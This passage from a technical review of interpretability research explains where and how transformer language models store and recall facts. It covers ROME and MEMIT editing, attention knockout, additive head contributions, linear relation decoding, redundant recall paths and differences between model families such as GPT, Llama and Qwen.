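The result held for GPT-2 XL, for zsRE, and when the researchers located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them. A link should have been easiest to see in 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, but for ROME, tracing raised the explained variance for those facts only from 92.7% to 92.9%.

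### What changes along with the answer

Niu and colleagues tested whether a model edited with a new fact, such as a new capital for Canada, can use that fact in many ways, as a person can. They edited GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B with ROME, then asked for the new fact in reverse or with a synonym.

| Test | GPT-2 XL | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited statement, three sets of facts | 96.4% to 99.8% | 100% |
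| Capitals in reverse, two sets | 23.7% and 25.2% | 33.4% and 33.6% |
| Occupation instead of field of work | 52.4% | 58.4% |

In the last row, a model that had learned that a philosopher's field was linguistics should also have called him a linguist.

The reversed test is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose an edit makes Rome the capital of Canada. If the model still completes "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy", that doesn't contradict the edit, because the edit doesn't imply that Italy has lost its capital. Unedited models also often fail to reverse facts, and Meng and colleagues acknowledge that ROME needs a separate edit for each direction.

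An edit made with one name can fail to carry over to a synonym. After one such edit, GPT-2 XL recommended a lawyer for "my toothache" but still recommended a dentist for "my tooth pain". We would expect this from the formula, because ROME attaches the new value to the key for one name, and another name for the same thing can produce a different key.

Niu and colleagues also applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. In BERT, one neuron was important for the plural words "these" and "those" in every word pair they tested, and switching it off made plural words less likely. The method narrowed grammar down to a few neurons about as well as it did facts, and found them in the same top layers. But changing the grammar neurons reversed the model's choice between the right and wrong forms in at most 5.2% of cases.

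"What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?" concludes that MLPs store patterns of "token expression" and not knowledge. This disagreement is partly about the word "knowledge". If a factual association is only a triple that the model can complete, then the model's failure to reverse it or recognise a synonym doesn't show that the association is stored elsewhere. The paper's grammar results matter more for the question of where facts are stored, because they show that a method can pick out influential neurons without finding anything specific to facts.

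### Damage to related facts

An edit can also damage facts it was meant to leave unchanged. Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, using a two-layer transformer trained on invented facts about 2,048 entities arranged in three different rings. Each fact specifies which entity is up to four places clockwise or anticlockwise from another. After training, the model's hidden states also formed a ring, with neighbouring entities close together.

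The researchers then used ROME to write in false neighbours. An edit that put an entity one place away from its true position reduced accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on facts the edit was meant to preserve. The loss was 66.7 points at two places and 75.4 at four. The distances between hidden states also changed about 15 times as much at four places as at one, and plots of the edited model no longer showed a clear ring. Even edits that corrected a mistake reduced accuracy by about 22 points on average.

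These losses are much larger than the 2.7 points that similar subjects lost when Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL. The tests aren't directly comparable, but a two-layer model whose facts all depend on the same three rings is probably much easier to damage.

The effect does appear in a larger model. Nishi and colleagues used MEMIT to change the order of the months in Llama 3 8B, for example by making "July" the month eight months after January. The further the new answers were from the right ones, the more the ring of months was distorted and the worse the model did on a general reasoning test. They think this link is causal but don't claim to have proved it.

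Edits may spread to other facts because unrelated facts overlap in the same weights, as they do in superposition. If so, a fact has no weights of its own in the matrix for an edit to replace, even if one layer contributes most to recalling it.

### From a working edit to a stored fact

Changing a fact by editing an MLP doesn't prove that the fact was stored there, because the edit could override a fact retrieved elsewhere. The argument for storage starts from tracing, which suggests that certain MLPs recall facts at the last subject token. It then adds that editing one of these MLPs changes a fact in several wordings and leaves most other facts alone.

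Suppose layer 5 retrieves "Seattle" and leaves its logit 5 points above that of "Paris". An edit at layer 18 that adds 9 points to "Paris" puts it 4 points ahead, which makes it about 55 times as likely as "Seattle". The model now gives the new answer, although the edit didn't change the weights that retrieved the old one. Hase and colleagues suggest that something like this explains their results. They think many layers could store a given fact, but only some do.

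The zsRE results also suggest that a successful edit is weak evidence that the layer already stored the fact. GPT-2 XL answered only 22.2% of the questions correctly before editing, but ROME's edits succeeded on 99.8%. For most of the questions, then, the model probably had no correct association for the edit to strengthen or replace.

Erasing a fact by searching for weights that make the answer less likely has the same weakness. The search can add a signal against "Spain" without removing whatever produced that answer. A related effect appeared in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, where retrained models still accepted outdated answers.

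Meng and colleagues conjecture that any middle MLP layer could store any fact equally well, which offers a possible defence of the middle-layer hypothesis. If so, an edit need not work best exactly where tracing finds the fact, and the results of Hase and colleagues don't refute the conjecture. But a successful edit in one middle layer then wouldn't show which layer held the fact before. ROME also gets high rewrite scores far outside the middle layers, which the conjecture doesn't predict.

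Hase and colleagues cite the layer-swapping study behind this conjecture as evidence for the opposite, that swapping arbitrary layers does great damage. Both readings could be right if swapping neighbouring layers is mostly harmless and swapping distant ones is not.

Editing supports the hypothesis fairly well on one point, the importance of the last subject token. Edits at other tokens carried over poorly to new wordings or damaged other facts, and edits at the last subject token had less of either problem. Later layers can evidently read an answer from that position and use it in different sentences. Hase and colleagues accept this point and still see a use for tracing. They think tracing shows where the hidden states carry information about a fact, while editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer.

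## How the model gets from the subject to the answer

To complete "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple", a model has to combine "Beats" and "Music" into one name, recall facts about the company, and select its owner. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings et al., 2023) traces this process in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. In its account, MLPs add many facts about the subject at its last token, and attention in later layers extracts the one needed to complete the prompt. Later studies support much of this but suggest that the answer is often a sum of several partial signals. How the MLPs look up the facts is still largely unexplained.

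### Four steps in one prompt

1. *Gathering the name:* in the first layers, attention at "Music" brings in information about "Beats".
2. *Subject enrichment:* MLPs at "Music" add information related to the company.
3. *Relation propagation:* attention carries information about "owned" to "by", the last token of the prompt.
4. *Attribute extraction:* in later layers, attention at "by" reads the enriched vector at "Music" and adds "Apple" to the residual stream.

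The evidence for how a model combines the parts of a name comes mainly from a later study of athletes. Geva and colleagues tested the other steps on CounterFact prompts that each model completes correctly, 1,209 for GPT-2 XL and 1,199 for GPT-J. The GPT-2 XL prompts are probably the same ones in which Saynova and colleagues later found that the model was likely using shortcuts in many cases, so averages over these prompts may mix recall with educated guessing.

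### Blocking attention

An attention head gives each token it can read a score, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention knockout sets a chosen token's score to −∞, which makes its weight zero. Suppose a head at "by" gives "Music" a score of 2, "owned" 1 and "by" itself 0. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking "Music" changes them to 0, 0.73 and 0.27, so the head also reads more from the other two tokens.

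Geva and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt, in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the rest of the prompt lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information about the subject does.

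The 60% figure somewhat overstates the subject's importance. GPT models rely on attention to the first token of a prompt, whatever that token is, and many prompts begin with the subject. When the researchers left attention to the first token intact, blocking the subject lowered the probability by at most 40%.

In another experiment, the prompt's last token could attend to only one of the subject's tokens. The model usually kept its answer if that was the subject's last token. Otherwise the answer's probability typically fell by 50% to 100%. This is good evidence that the last subject token is important, and unlike causal tracing, it doesn't depend on adding noise.

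However, knockout can miss indirect routes. If attention has already copied information from "Music" to "owned" in an earlier layer, that information can still reach "by" through "owned".

### What the subject's vector contains

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the last subject token and looked at the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then calculated the attributes rate, the share of these tokens that also appear in Wikipedia paragraphs mentioning the subject. Before calculating it, they removed common words and very short tokens, which left about 1,150 candidates per subject for GPT-2 XL.

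| Where they measured the attributes rate | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the subject's token embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single token embedding | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Last subject token, upper layers | Nearly 50% | Nearly 50% |

The layers add much that the embeddings lack. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". But the top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Thailand" and "Bangkok" as well as "Indonesia" and "Jakarta". A high attributes rate shows that a vector contains words related to the subject, but those words may not be correct facts about it.

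The researchers then set the outputs of ten neighbouring MLPs at this token to zero. Removing the early MLPs of GPT-2 XL lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 by about 88%, while removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. They concluded that early MLPs store facts, as do the middle ones that causal tracing had pointed to. The result doesn't show how much each layer stores, because removing the early MLPs also changes the input to the later ones.

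### What attention adds

A head's weights determine how much it reads from each token, but the head also transforms what it reads. Its output at the last token is

output = Σ A(j) x(j) W_VO

Here x(j) is the (rescaled) vector at token j, A(j) is the attention weight, and W_VO is the head's trained matrix. A head that only copied would pass on x(j) nearly unchanged. But a different W_VO could turn a vector for "iPod" into one for "Apple", in which case the head itself stores the association.

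Geva and colleagues counted an extraction whenever the top token in an attention layer's output at the end of the prompt matched the model's final answer. They did the same for MLPs.

| Prompts with an extraction in at least one layer | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| By attention | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| By attention, with the subject blocked | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| By attention, with the rest of the prompt blocked | 31.5% | 45.6% |
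| By an MLP | 31.3% | 41.0% |

When attention extracted the right answer from the last subject token, that answer ranked only about 1,000th there on average, so attention did more than pass on the top candidate. But the logit lens, which produced this ranking, may understate how clearly the subject's vector contained the answer.

Extraction also depends on enrichment. When the researchers gave the attention layers subject vectors from early in the network, the extraction rate fell by up to half.

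They then multiplied W_VO by the embeddings on both sides to see which output tokens each head associates with each input token. In 30.2% of GPT-2 XL's extractions and 39.3% of GPT-J's, at least one head had the right answer among its top ten for one of the subject's tokens. A head in layer 37 of GPT-2 XL linked "iPod" with "Apple". Another linked "van" with "Dutch" and "Amsterdam", which helped with a prompt about the theologian Philippus van Limborch. That link isn't knowledge about him, since it would apply to anyone with "van" in their name.

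For most of these prompts, attention delivers information that already favours the answer. GPT-2 small seems to retrieve capitals differently. Lv and colleagues found that the country's name became prominent at the end of the prompt one layer before the capital did, which suggests that the model looks up the capital at that position. Similarly, *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) summarises other work as showing that when the relation follows the subject, enrichment and extraction can also happen at the relation's tokens and the last token.

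### Partial answers that add up

A model can recall a fact by combining the outputs of several components, even if no single component identifies the answer. If some components make words associated with the Colosseum more likely and others make names of countries more likely, "Italy" can become the most likely answer because it fits both groups. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found this pattern in Pythia-2.8B, using 106 handwritten prompts about ten relations.

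They converted the output of each attention head and MLP at the last token into logits, as the logit lens does for a whole hidden state, and split each head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They sorted the contributions into four groups:

- *Subject heads* read mostly from the subject and favour facts about it. On average, they get over ten times as much support for the right answer from the subject's tokens as from the relation's.
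- *Relation heads* do the opposite and favour many possible answers to the question, such as the names of countries.
- *Mixed heads* fall between these limits, which the researchers admit are somewhat arbitrary.
- *MLPs* at the last token also favour many possible answers, mostly regardless of the subject.

The table uses invented logits for "The Colosseum is in the country of".

| Contribution | "Italy" | "Rome" | "Spain" |
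|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Relation heads | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
| Mixed heads | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| MLPs | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| Total | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.9 |

Here the subject heads on their own would make "Rome" the top answer, and the relation heads or the MLPs on their own would make it "Spain". All the components together, including the mixed heads, make "Italy" exp(1.3), or about 3.7, times as likely as "Spain". Without the mixed heads, "Italy" would still score higher than "Spain", 3.0 to 2.3.

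The same thing can happen inside one head. These are measured values for head 15 in layer 22 on "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of":

| Token | From the subject | From the relation | Whole head |
|---|---|---|---|
| "basketball" | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| "games" | About 0.27 | 1.082 | 1.354 |
| "sports" | 0.344 | 0.990 | 1.340 |

(The 0.27 is calculated from the other two values. Small remainders come from other tokens.) The relation's tokens favour "games", but the head's contribution from "Michael Jordan" is large enough to put "basketball" ahead. The lead is only 0.073, so a confident answer needs many such contributions.

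Across all prompts, subject heads supplied 18% of the right answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. These shares exclude several components that lowered the logit. The importance of each group varied greatly between relations. For athletes' sports, removing the subject heads' direct contribution raised the loss by only 17%, and the probability of the right sport fell from roughly 51% to 45%. Removing the MLPs' direct contribution raised the loss by 483%, and the probability fell to roughly 2%.

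The MLPs matter so much because they make sports more likely than all other possible next words. A logit difference between two sports would mostly not measure this effect.

Addition also explains some of the model's high-ranking wrong answers. When asked which country the Eiffel Tower is in, Pythia-2.8B ranked "France" first, "Belgium" second and "Paris" third. "Belgium" fits only the relation, and "Paris" fits only the subject. Some subject heads favoured "basketball" when the prompt asked which country Michael Jordan was from.

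This kind of sum can be enough for recall in a small theoretical model. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a single attention layer without MLPs can recall facts perfectly if one head selects answers that suit the relation and another filters out those that don't belong to the subject. The proof shows that such weights exist, but not that training a large model would find them.

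### How the relation selects the answer

Geva and colleagues describe the vector at the last token as a query containing the relation, which determines what attention extracts from the subject. In an additive account, some heads can read from the subject in much the same way whatever the question is, while others separately favour answers that suit the question. Chughtai and colleagues found only a handful of subject heads whose attention changed with the relation in an understandable way, all of which dealt with countries.

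More recent evidence suggests that the relation matters more. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) examines facts that depend on the year. Changing the relation changed which heads read from the subject, and the heads most sensitive to this change helped produce the right answer. Both accounts could be partly right, because small shifts in attention across many heads may matter even if few heads switch on for one relation and off for another.

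*Beyond Importance* (2026) used a form of activation patching on GPT-2 small. Replacing the attention output of layer 9 with the output from another prompt had an effect about five times smaller when the two prompts had the same subject (0.014 instead of 0.067). Having the same relation made little difference. This supports the idea that late attention retrieves information about the subject.

The first MLP, by contrast, mainly carried information about the relation. It had the largest effect of all 24 attention and MLP layers in this test, although it ranked between ninth and thirteenth under three common methods. This agrees with a result from GPT-2 XL, where Geva and colleagues replaced the vectors of all non-subject tokens with versions from earlier in the model. Attention extracted the answer in about 5% of cases with bare embeddings, but in about 59% with vectors from after the first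 layer. The relation's tokens seem to need much less processing than the subject's.

Information about the subject and the relation doesn't stay fully separate. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found a relation head that favoured "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while reading only from the relation's tokens. When they blocked attention from those tokens to the subject, the head favoured the same sports for everyone. Information about the athlete had evidently moved to the relation's tokens first. Chughtai and colleagues expect larger models to have more sophisticated circuits, although a comparison of two sizes is weak evidence for a trend.

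### When extraction is close to a linear map

If the attention heads give the subject a fixed weight, their combined output is a linear function of the subject's vector, apart from rescaling. One matrix could then extract the capital of any country. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the whole path is also linear, from s, a middle-layer vector at the last subject token, to F(s), the final vector at the end of the prompt.

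Near a known subject s₀, a function can be approximated by its value there plus its slope times the distance:

F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + W(s − s₀) = Ws + b

W contains the derivative of each output number with respect to each input number. The researchers averaged W and b over eight subjects for each relation, such as eight musicians and their instruments. This map gave too little weight to differences between subjects, so they multiplied W by a constant, 2.25 for GPT-J. They then checked whether the scaled map gave the same first token as GPT-J for new subjects, using only facts that GPT-J recalls correctly.

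The linear map worked for most subjects in 48% of the 47 relations. Only 26 of the relations were factual, and the others covered common sense, grammar and stereotypes, so the share for factual relations alone may be different.

| Relation | Same answer as GPT-J | Successful changes of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative of an adjective | 93% | 97% |
| Capital of a country | 84% | 94% |
| Sport of an athlete | 78% | 90% |
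| Occupation of a person | 41% | 55% |

For the last column, the researchers used the map in reverse. To make GPT-J say that Miles Davis plays the guitar, they took the final vectors for "trumpet" (o) and "guitar" (o′) and changed the vector at "Davis" by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

In practice they used an approximate inverse that leaves out the directions in which W has little effect. The edits often worked, which suggests that GPT-J uses the same information as the map. Correct predictions alone would have been weaker evidence, because the map might have relied on information that GPT-J doesn't use.

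Hernandez and colleagues found that no linear method they tried matched GPT-J's answers about companies' chief executives more than 6% of the time, even though GPT-J could name dozens of them. They noticed that the relations on which these methods did worst often had people or companies as answers, and suggest that choosing among so many possible names may take a more complicated process spread over several layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that a relation's range of possible answers predicts how well simple classifiers work on the outputs of attention heads.

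Linear maps can also recover facts that the model doesn't state. The researchers put a false statement, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", in the prompt twice and had GPT-J complete the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 prompts, GPT-J gave the right answer only 2% of the time, while the linear map, applied at the last mention of the subject, gave it 54% of the time. The subject's vector often still contained the fact, even though the repetition had changed the model's output.

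### Reading the lookup neuron by neuron

None of these results explains how MLPs get from a name to a fact. In the simplest account, one neuron responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together, and its output weights add "basketball". *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (Beckmann, 2026) uses this as an idealised example of retrieval from weights. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how Pythia-2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players.

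The researchers chose people because a single part of a name is rarely enough to identify someone. Adam Smith, Adam Driver and Will Smith share parts of their names but have little else in common, so the model has to respond to combinations. The researchers kept only athletes for whom the model gave the right sport a probability above 50%, which probably let in some lucky guesses. They put one solved example about golf before each prompt.

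They then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones, as the second post in the series from Google DeepMind describes:

| Version of the model | Right sport |
|---|---|
| Full model, selected athletes | 100% |
| One head's matrix reads the sport directly from the athlete's last name token | 98% |
| The same, with only the name as input and no attention from layer 2 on | Up to 94% |
| The same, with the MLPs stopping at layer 6 | 85% |

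When the model recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, attention in layers 0 and 1 first combines the tokens of the athlete's name. MLPs in layers 2 to 6, which are early in the 32-layer network, then do most of the lookup. After that, a linear map can extract the sport, as it can in GPT-J. The model also looks up the sport when the prompt contains only the name, which strongly supports the idea that it retrieves facts about the subject (enrichment) before it processes the question.

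For two-token names, the gathering step could be reduced to adding one vector for the first name and one for the last. A linear map can't get every sport right from this sum, because it would give each first name and each last name a fixed score per sport, which fails when the sport depends on the combination. The MLPs therefore have to do something nonlinear.

The researchers could not fully explain how the model looks up facts about a person. They found that the lookup was spread over many neurons and several layers, and that the layers depended on one another's output. They ruled out the simplest idea, that single neurons recognise a full name and output all the known facts about that person in one step. Their best guess was that some layers turn each name into a distinctive but otherwise meaningless code, which later layers convert into facts. They call this "hash and lookup", but they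 found it false in its strongest form and at best part of the explanation.

They suspect superposition because the model has to store more facts than it has neurons. The five MLPs in layers 2 to 6 have 51,200 neurons in total, too few for every person, place and work to have its own. Facts about different people are also easy to compress, since the model seldom needs to recall two athletes at the same token. If each neuron helps to store many unrelated facts, the activity of a single neuron will be hard to interpret.

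The scattered lookup fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. Nanda and colleagues also think pure memorisation may have no meaningful intermediate steps to find, because nothing about the names "Michael" and "Jordan" implies basketball. They recommend treating the early MLPs as a kind of embedding table for whole names and studying the vectors they produce. Nanda later called the results "fairly negative", though he still counted the circuit analysis among the studies of factual recall he trusts most.

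## Whether a fact has one location, and whether it is the same in other models

Recalling a fact usually takes several layers, and a model can often reach the same answer through different layers if researchers force it to, so each fact is unlikely to be stored in one place. The location also seems to vary between model families. Qwen models, for example, may rely more on early attention than GPT-2 does. Researchers have found little sign that the location changes steadily with size, but few comparisons separate size from other differences between models.

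A fact can lack a single location because it is distributed, with several layers each supplying a necessary part, or because it is redundant, with more than one set of layers able to produce it. Removing one of these layers would destroy a purely distributed fact but leave a redundant one intact.

### Finding a minimal set of layers

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg studied factual retrieval in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They gave each model 2,000 CounterFact prompts that it completes correctly with a one-token answer. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

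They first looked for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the subject. To do this, they copied the subject's hidden states after one layer into every higher layer at the same tokens. They call this operation *lock*, because the subject's hidden states stop changing while the other tokens go through the network as usual. If the model still answers "German" after a lock at layer 9, it doesn't need the higher layers to process "Angela Merkel" further. The earliest layer where a lock works is the end of the path.

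A second operation, *isolate*, tests which of the earlier layers matter. It needs another subject of the same kind and length, such as Bill Gates, for whom the model answers "English". Isolating layers 4 and 8 works like this:

1. Layer 4 receives the original embedding of "Angela Merkel", as if layers 0 to 3 didn't exist.
2. Layer 8 receives the output of layer 4.
3. In the other layers below 8, the subject's states come from the run about Bill Gates, so later tokens can't read anything about Merkel there.

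If the model still answers "German", it didn't need the skipped layers to tell Merkel from Gates.

A path that ends at layer 9 already has 512 possible combinations of earlier layers, so the researchers used a greedy search. It starts at the embedding, jumps to the highest layer that keeps the answer right, and repeats from there without looking ahead. In the Merkel example, jumping from the embedding to layer 5 produced the wrong answer, "English", but jumping to layer 4 kept the answer right. The next jump reached layer 8.

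| Average over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Layer where the path ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Steps in the path | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |

Both models finish processing the subject early, although some facts take until layer 15 or even 20. Llama paths average 5.9 steps, only 0.7 fewer than a path through every layer up to 4.6 would have, since layers are numbered from 0 and the embedding counts as a step. Two-thirds of the Llama paths skip no layers, so "non-contiguous" in the paper's title describes Qwen3 much better than Llama.

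### What a necessary layer contributes

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store each fact across several layers. Their results are good evidence that one layer rarely retrieves a fact alone, but a layer can be necessary without storing any part of the fact. It might gather the parts of a name, as the first two layers of Pythia-2.8B did for athletes, or convert an answer into a form that later layers can use. The researchers allow for these roles. Because isolate keeps or skips whole layers, it can't show whether attention or the MLP was responsible for a layer's effect.

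The choice of Bill Gates could also have affected the paths, since the skipped layers supplied conflicting information. To check this, the researchers repeated the search but filled the skipped layers with Merkel's own most recent state. The average path shortened only slightly, from 5.91 to 5.88 steps in Llama and from 7.97 to 7.92 in Qwen3.

They also tested whether the subject's final state, at the end of the path, is enough for the model to recall the fact. When they replaced it and all later states with those of the other subject, the model stopped giving the right answer for more than 99% of facts, so recall depends on this state or something derived from it. But when they kept it and replaced all earlier states, Llama gave the right answer for only 55.5% of facts and Qwen3 for 44.0%.

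The conflicting information in the early layers can't explain all of these failures. When the researchers put the final state into every layer, so that nothing about the other subject remained, Llama still failed on 37% of facts and Qwen3 on 63%. This test also has a weakness, because early layers don't normally receive such a highly processed vector. Later tokens apparently often read the subject at several stages.

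In another test, about half of the Llama paths and 64% of the Qwen3 paths needed at least one of their layers to pass information from the subject to later tokens. In about 15% of all paths, this happened as early as layer 0. The researchers had not expected this, because the answer was very unlikely to be available that early. The first layer may pass on the subject's identity, with part of the lookup happening at later tokens. GPT-2 small seems to do something similar with capitals.

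### A second path to the same answer

To look for redundancy, Hochman and colleagues ran the search again without requiring the path to end at the earliest possible layer.

| Average over 2,000 facts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Facts with a different second path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Layer where the second path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Steps in the second path | 9.5 | 10.5 |

The percentages count any second path that differs at all from the first, but the averages show that the two usually differ a lot. The researchers also combined the start of one path with the end of the other. At least one such combination gave the right answer for about a third of the facts in each model.

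The second paths are deeper partly because the search always takes the longest jump available, which moves it toward late layers when nothing limits it. The end point also depends on what fills the skipped layers. When they held the subject's own recent state instead of another subject's, the second path ended at layer 17.7 in Llama and 20.9 in Qwen3. The number of steps changed much less. Recalling a fact may therefore take a certain amount of processing, but not at a particular depth.

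These results show that later layers can turn an almost unprocessed name into an answer, but in an ordinary run those layers never receive such an input. The researchers acknowledge that the model may use the second paths only when someone intervenes, and that these paths could be leftovers from training. But the search looks for only one alternative per fact and can miss others, so the models may have more usable paths than it found.

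Hase and colleagues found that tracing doesn't predict where edits work. Hochman and colleagues think this may be because recall requires several processing steps. An edit could succeed by changing any necessary step, whether or not that layer supplied the fact. This is plausible, but they didn't edit any facts to test it. An edit can also succeed by overriding an answer from elsewhere, even if the edited layer wasn't on the original path.

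### Self-repair after damage

Removing part of a network can also change what the remaining parts do. Hochman and colleagues cite two earlier examples. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues reported that when they disabled the main components behind an answer, others became active and partly compensated for the loss. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had found backup attention heads in GPT-2 small that copied names mainly when the usual heads were disabled.

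Self-repair makes it hard to measure how much a component matters. In this invented example, two layers raise the logit of "Seattle":

| Contribution to "Seattle" | Normal run | Layer A disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Layer B | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| Total | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Disabling layer A lowers the total by only 0.6, although A supplied 2.0 in the normal run. A researcher who looked only at the final answer would conclude that A hardly mattered. Someone trying to erase the fact from A might find that the model still recalls it.

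Self-repair doesn't require a second copy of the fact. Suppose layer B adds 1.9 to the score for "Seattle" but subtracts 1.4 when layer A has already made that answer strong, for a net contribution of 0.5. If A is removed, B no longer subtracts anything, so its contribution rises to 1.9 with no new lookup. Late layers can work against a correct answer, as the last layer of GPT-2 small does when it lowers the probability of correct capitals.

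McGrath and colleagues mainly studied how information reaches the end of the prompt, while Hochman and colleagues studied how the model processes the subject. The two kinds of redundancy may be related, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the other.

### Early attention in Qwen models

Most of the evidence for the middle-layer MLP hypothesis comes from GPT models. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models from the GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. The DeepSeek models were Qwen and Llama models with further training. For each model, they chose 100 CounterFact facts that the model completes correctly and examined the last token of the subject.

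They first used causal tracing with noise. In most of the GPT and Llama models, restoring early MLP outputs did the most to recover the correct answer. In the Qwen models and the DeepSeek models based on them, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect, in some cases larger than that of the MLPs.

They then repeated the severing test, once for attention and once for the MLPs. The table shows how much of the restored state's effect disappeared when they severed the layers where the effects were most concentrated.

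| Model | Attention severed | MLPs severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11% | 89% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1 version of Qwen 1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this test, the Qwen models depend on MLPs about as much as Llama does, and on attention less than GPT-2 XL does. Choe and colleagues think the test understates the role of attention because information can take another route when only one layer is cut off. So they set the outputs of five neighbouring layers to zero and counted how many of the model's top 50 tokens were still related to the subject. The count dropped sharply when they removed early MLPs in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B. It also dropped sharply when they removed early attention in Qwen2.5 1.5B.

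The two tests are compatible if early attention prepares the subject's vector and the MLPs then look up the facts, because removing the preparation would ruin the lookup even if attention stored nothing. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* gives a similar explanation for GPT-J, where early attention had a strong effect at the last subject token but severing it made little difference. The paper concludes that this attention was probably recognising the subject's name.

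One result counts against this explanation for Qwen. If early attention only joined the parts of a name, it should matter much less for one-token names. But when Choe and colleagues tested 100 prompts with such names, early attention was still more important in the Qwen models than in GPT-2 XL or Llama 3.2 1B. However, an attention head can also read the token at its own position, so restoring its clean output could bring back the subject's identity, which the noise had hidden, without retrieving any facts.

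On the same prompts, where recall happens depends on the subject's length. With one-token names, the effect at the token right after the subject grew in every model tested. A short name may give a model too few positions to finish processing the subject, so some of that processing may happen at the next token.

Choe and colleagues suggest targeting attention more than MLPs when editing facts in Qwen models, but they did not test this. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* reports considerably worse results from editing attention instead of MLPs in GPT-J, though Qwen might respond differently.

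### Is grouped-query attention responsible?

In standard attention, each head has its own query and key matrices, which determine what it reads, and its own value matrix, which determines what it passes on. In grouped-query attention, several heads share the same keys and values, which saves memory when the model generates text. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) argues that this design concentrates recall in very few heads.

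The paper compares three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks are recalling facts, naming the right person in a sentence, and continuing a repeated sequence of tokens. Venkatesh wrote 493 factual prompts with one-token answers and disabled attention heads one after another until accuracy fell by 80%. The experiments don't test MLPs, so they can't show whether attention matters more than MLPs for recalling facts.

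On facts that every model in the family could recall, Pythia-1.4B took 50 removals and Qwen2.5-1.5B took only one. This overstates the contrast somewhat, because disabling one set of shared values in that Qwen model affects six heads, though six is still far fewer than 50.

The critical heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B were in layer 0. Disabling attention in that layer reduced factual accuracy by 97% and 93%, respectively. The layer probably doesn't store the facts, because its heads were also the most important for naming the right person in a sentence. Disabling them may remove something basic that the model needs for many tasks.

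Venkatesh thinks grouped-query attention is the simplest explanation, but acknowledges that the two families also differ in training text, tokenizer and training method. The prompts differed too, with plain sentences for Pythia and questions for Qwen. A fair test would be to train two models that differ only in their kind of attention.

Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B use grouped-query attention, as Qwen does, yet Choe and colleagues found that these Llama models recall facts mainly through early MLPs. Sharing keys and values therefore can't by itself explain Qwen's reliance on early attention. Choe and colleagues also looked at MLP width, the number of heads, the type of tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none of these matched the pattern. They suspect that a combination of design and training explains it.

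### Changes during training

*Time Course MechInterp* (Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tracks the components involved in recall during a model's training. It uses OLMo-7B, an open model whose developers published copies from many points in training. The study covers 40 of these copies, taken after 20 billion to 838 billion tokens, and the final model, which was trained on 2.7 trillion.

The researchers traced backwards through the network from the predicted token, keeping only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They did this for 160 facts about places, companies, sports, books and films, then sorted the attention heads by when each one contributed. General heads were active for most kinds of token, while the most specialised heads contributed only to the answers for particular facts.

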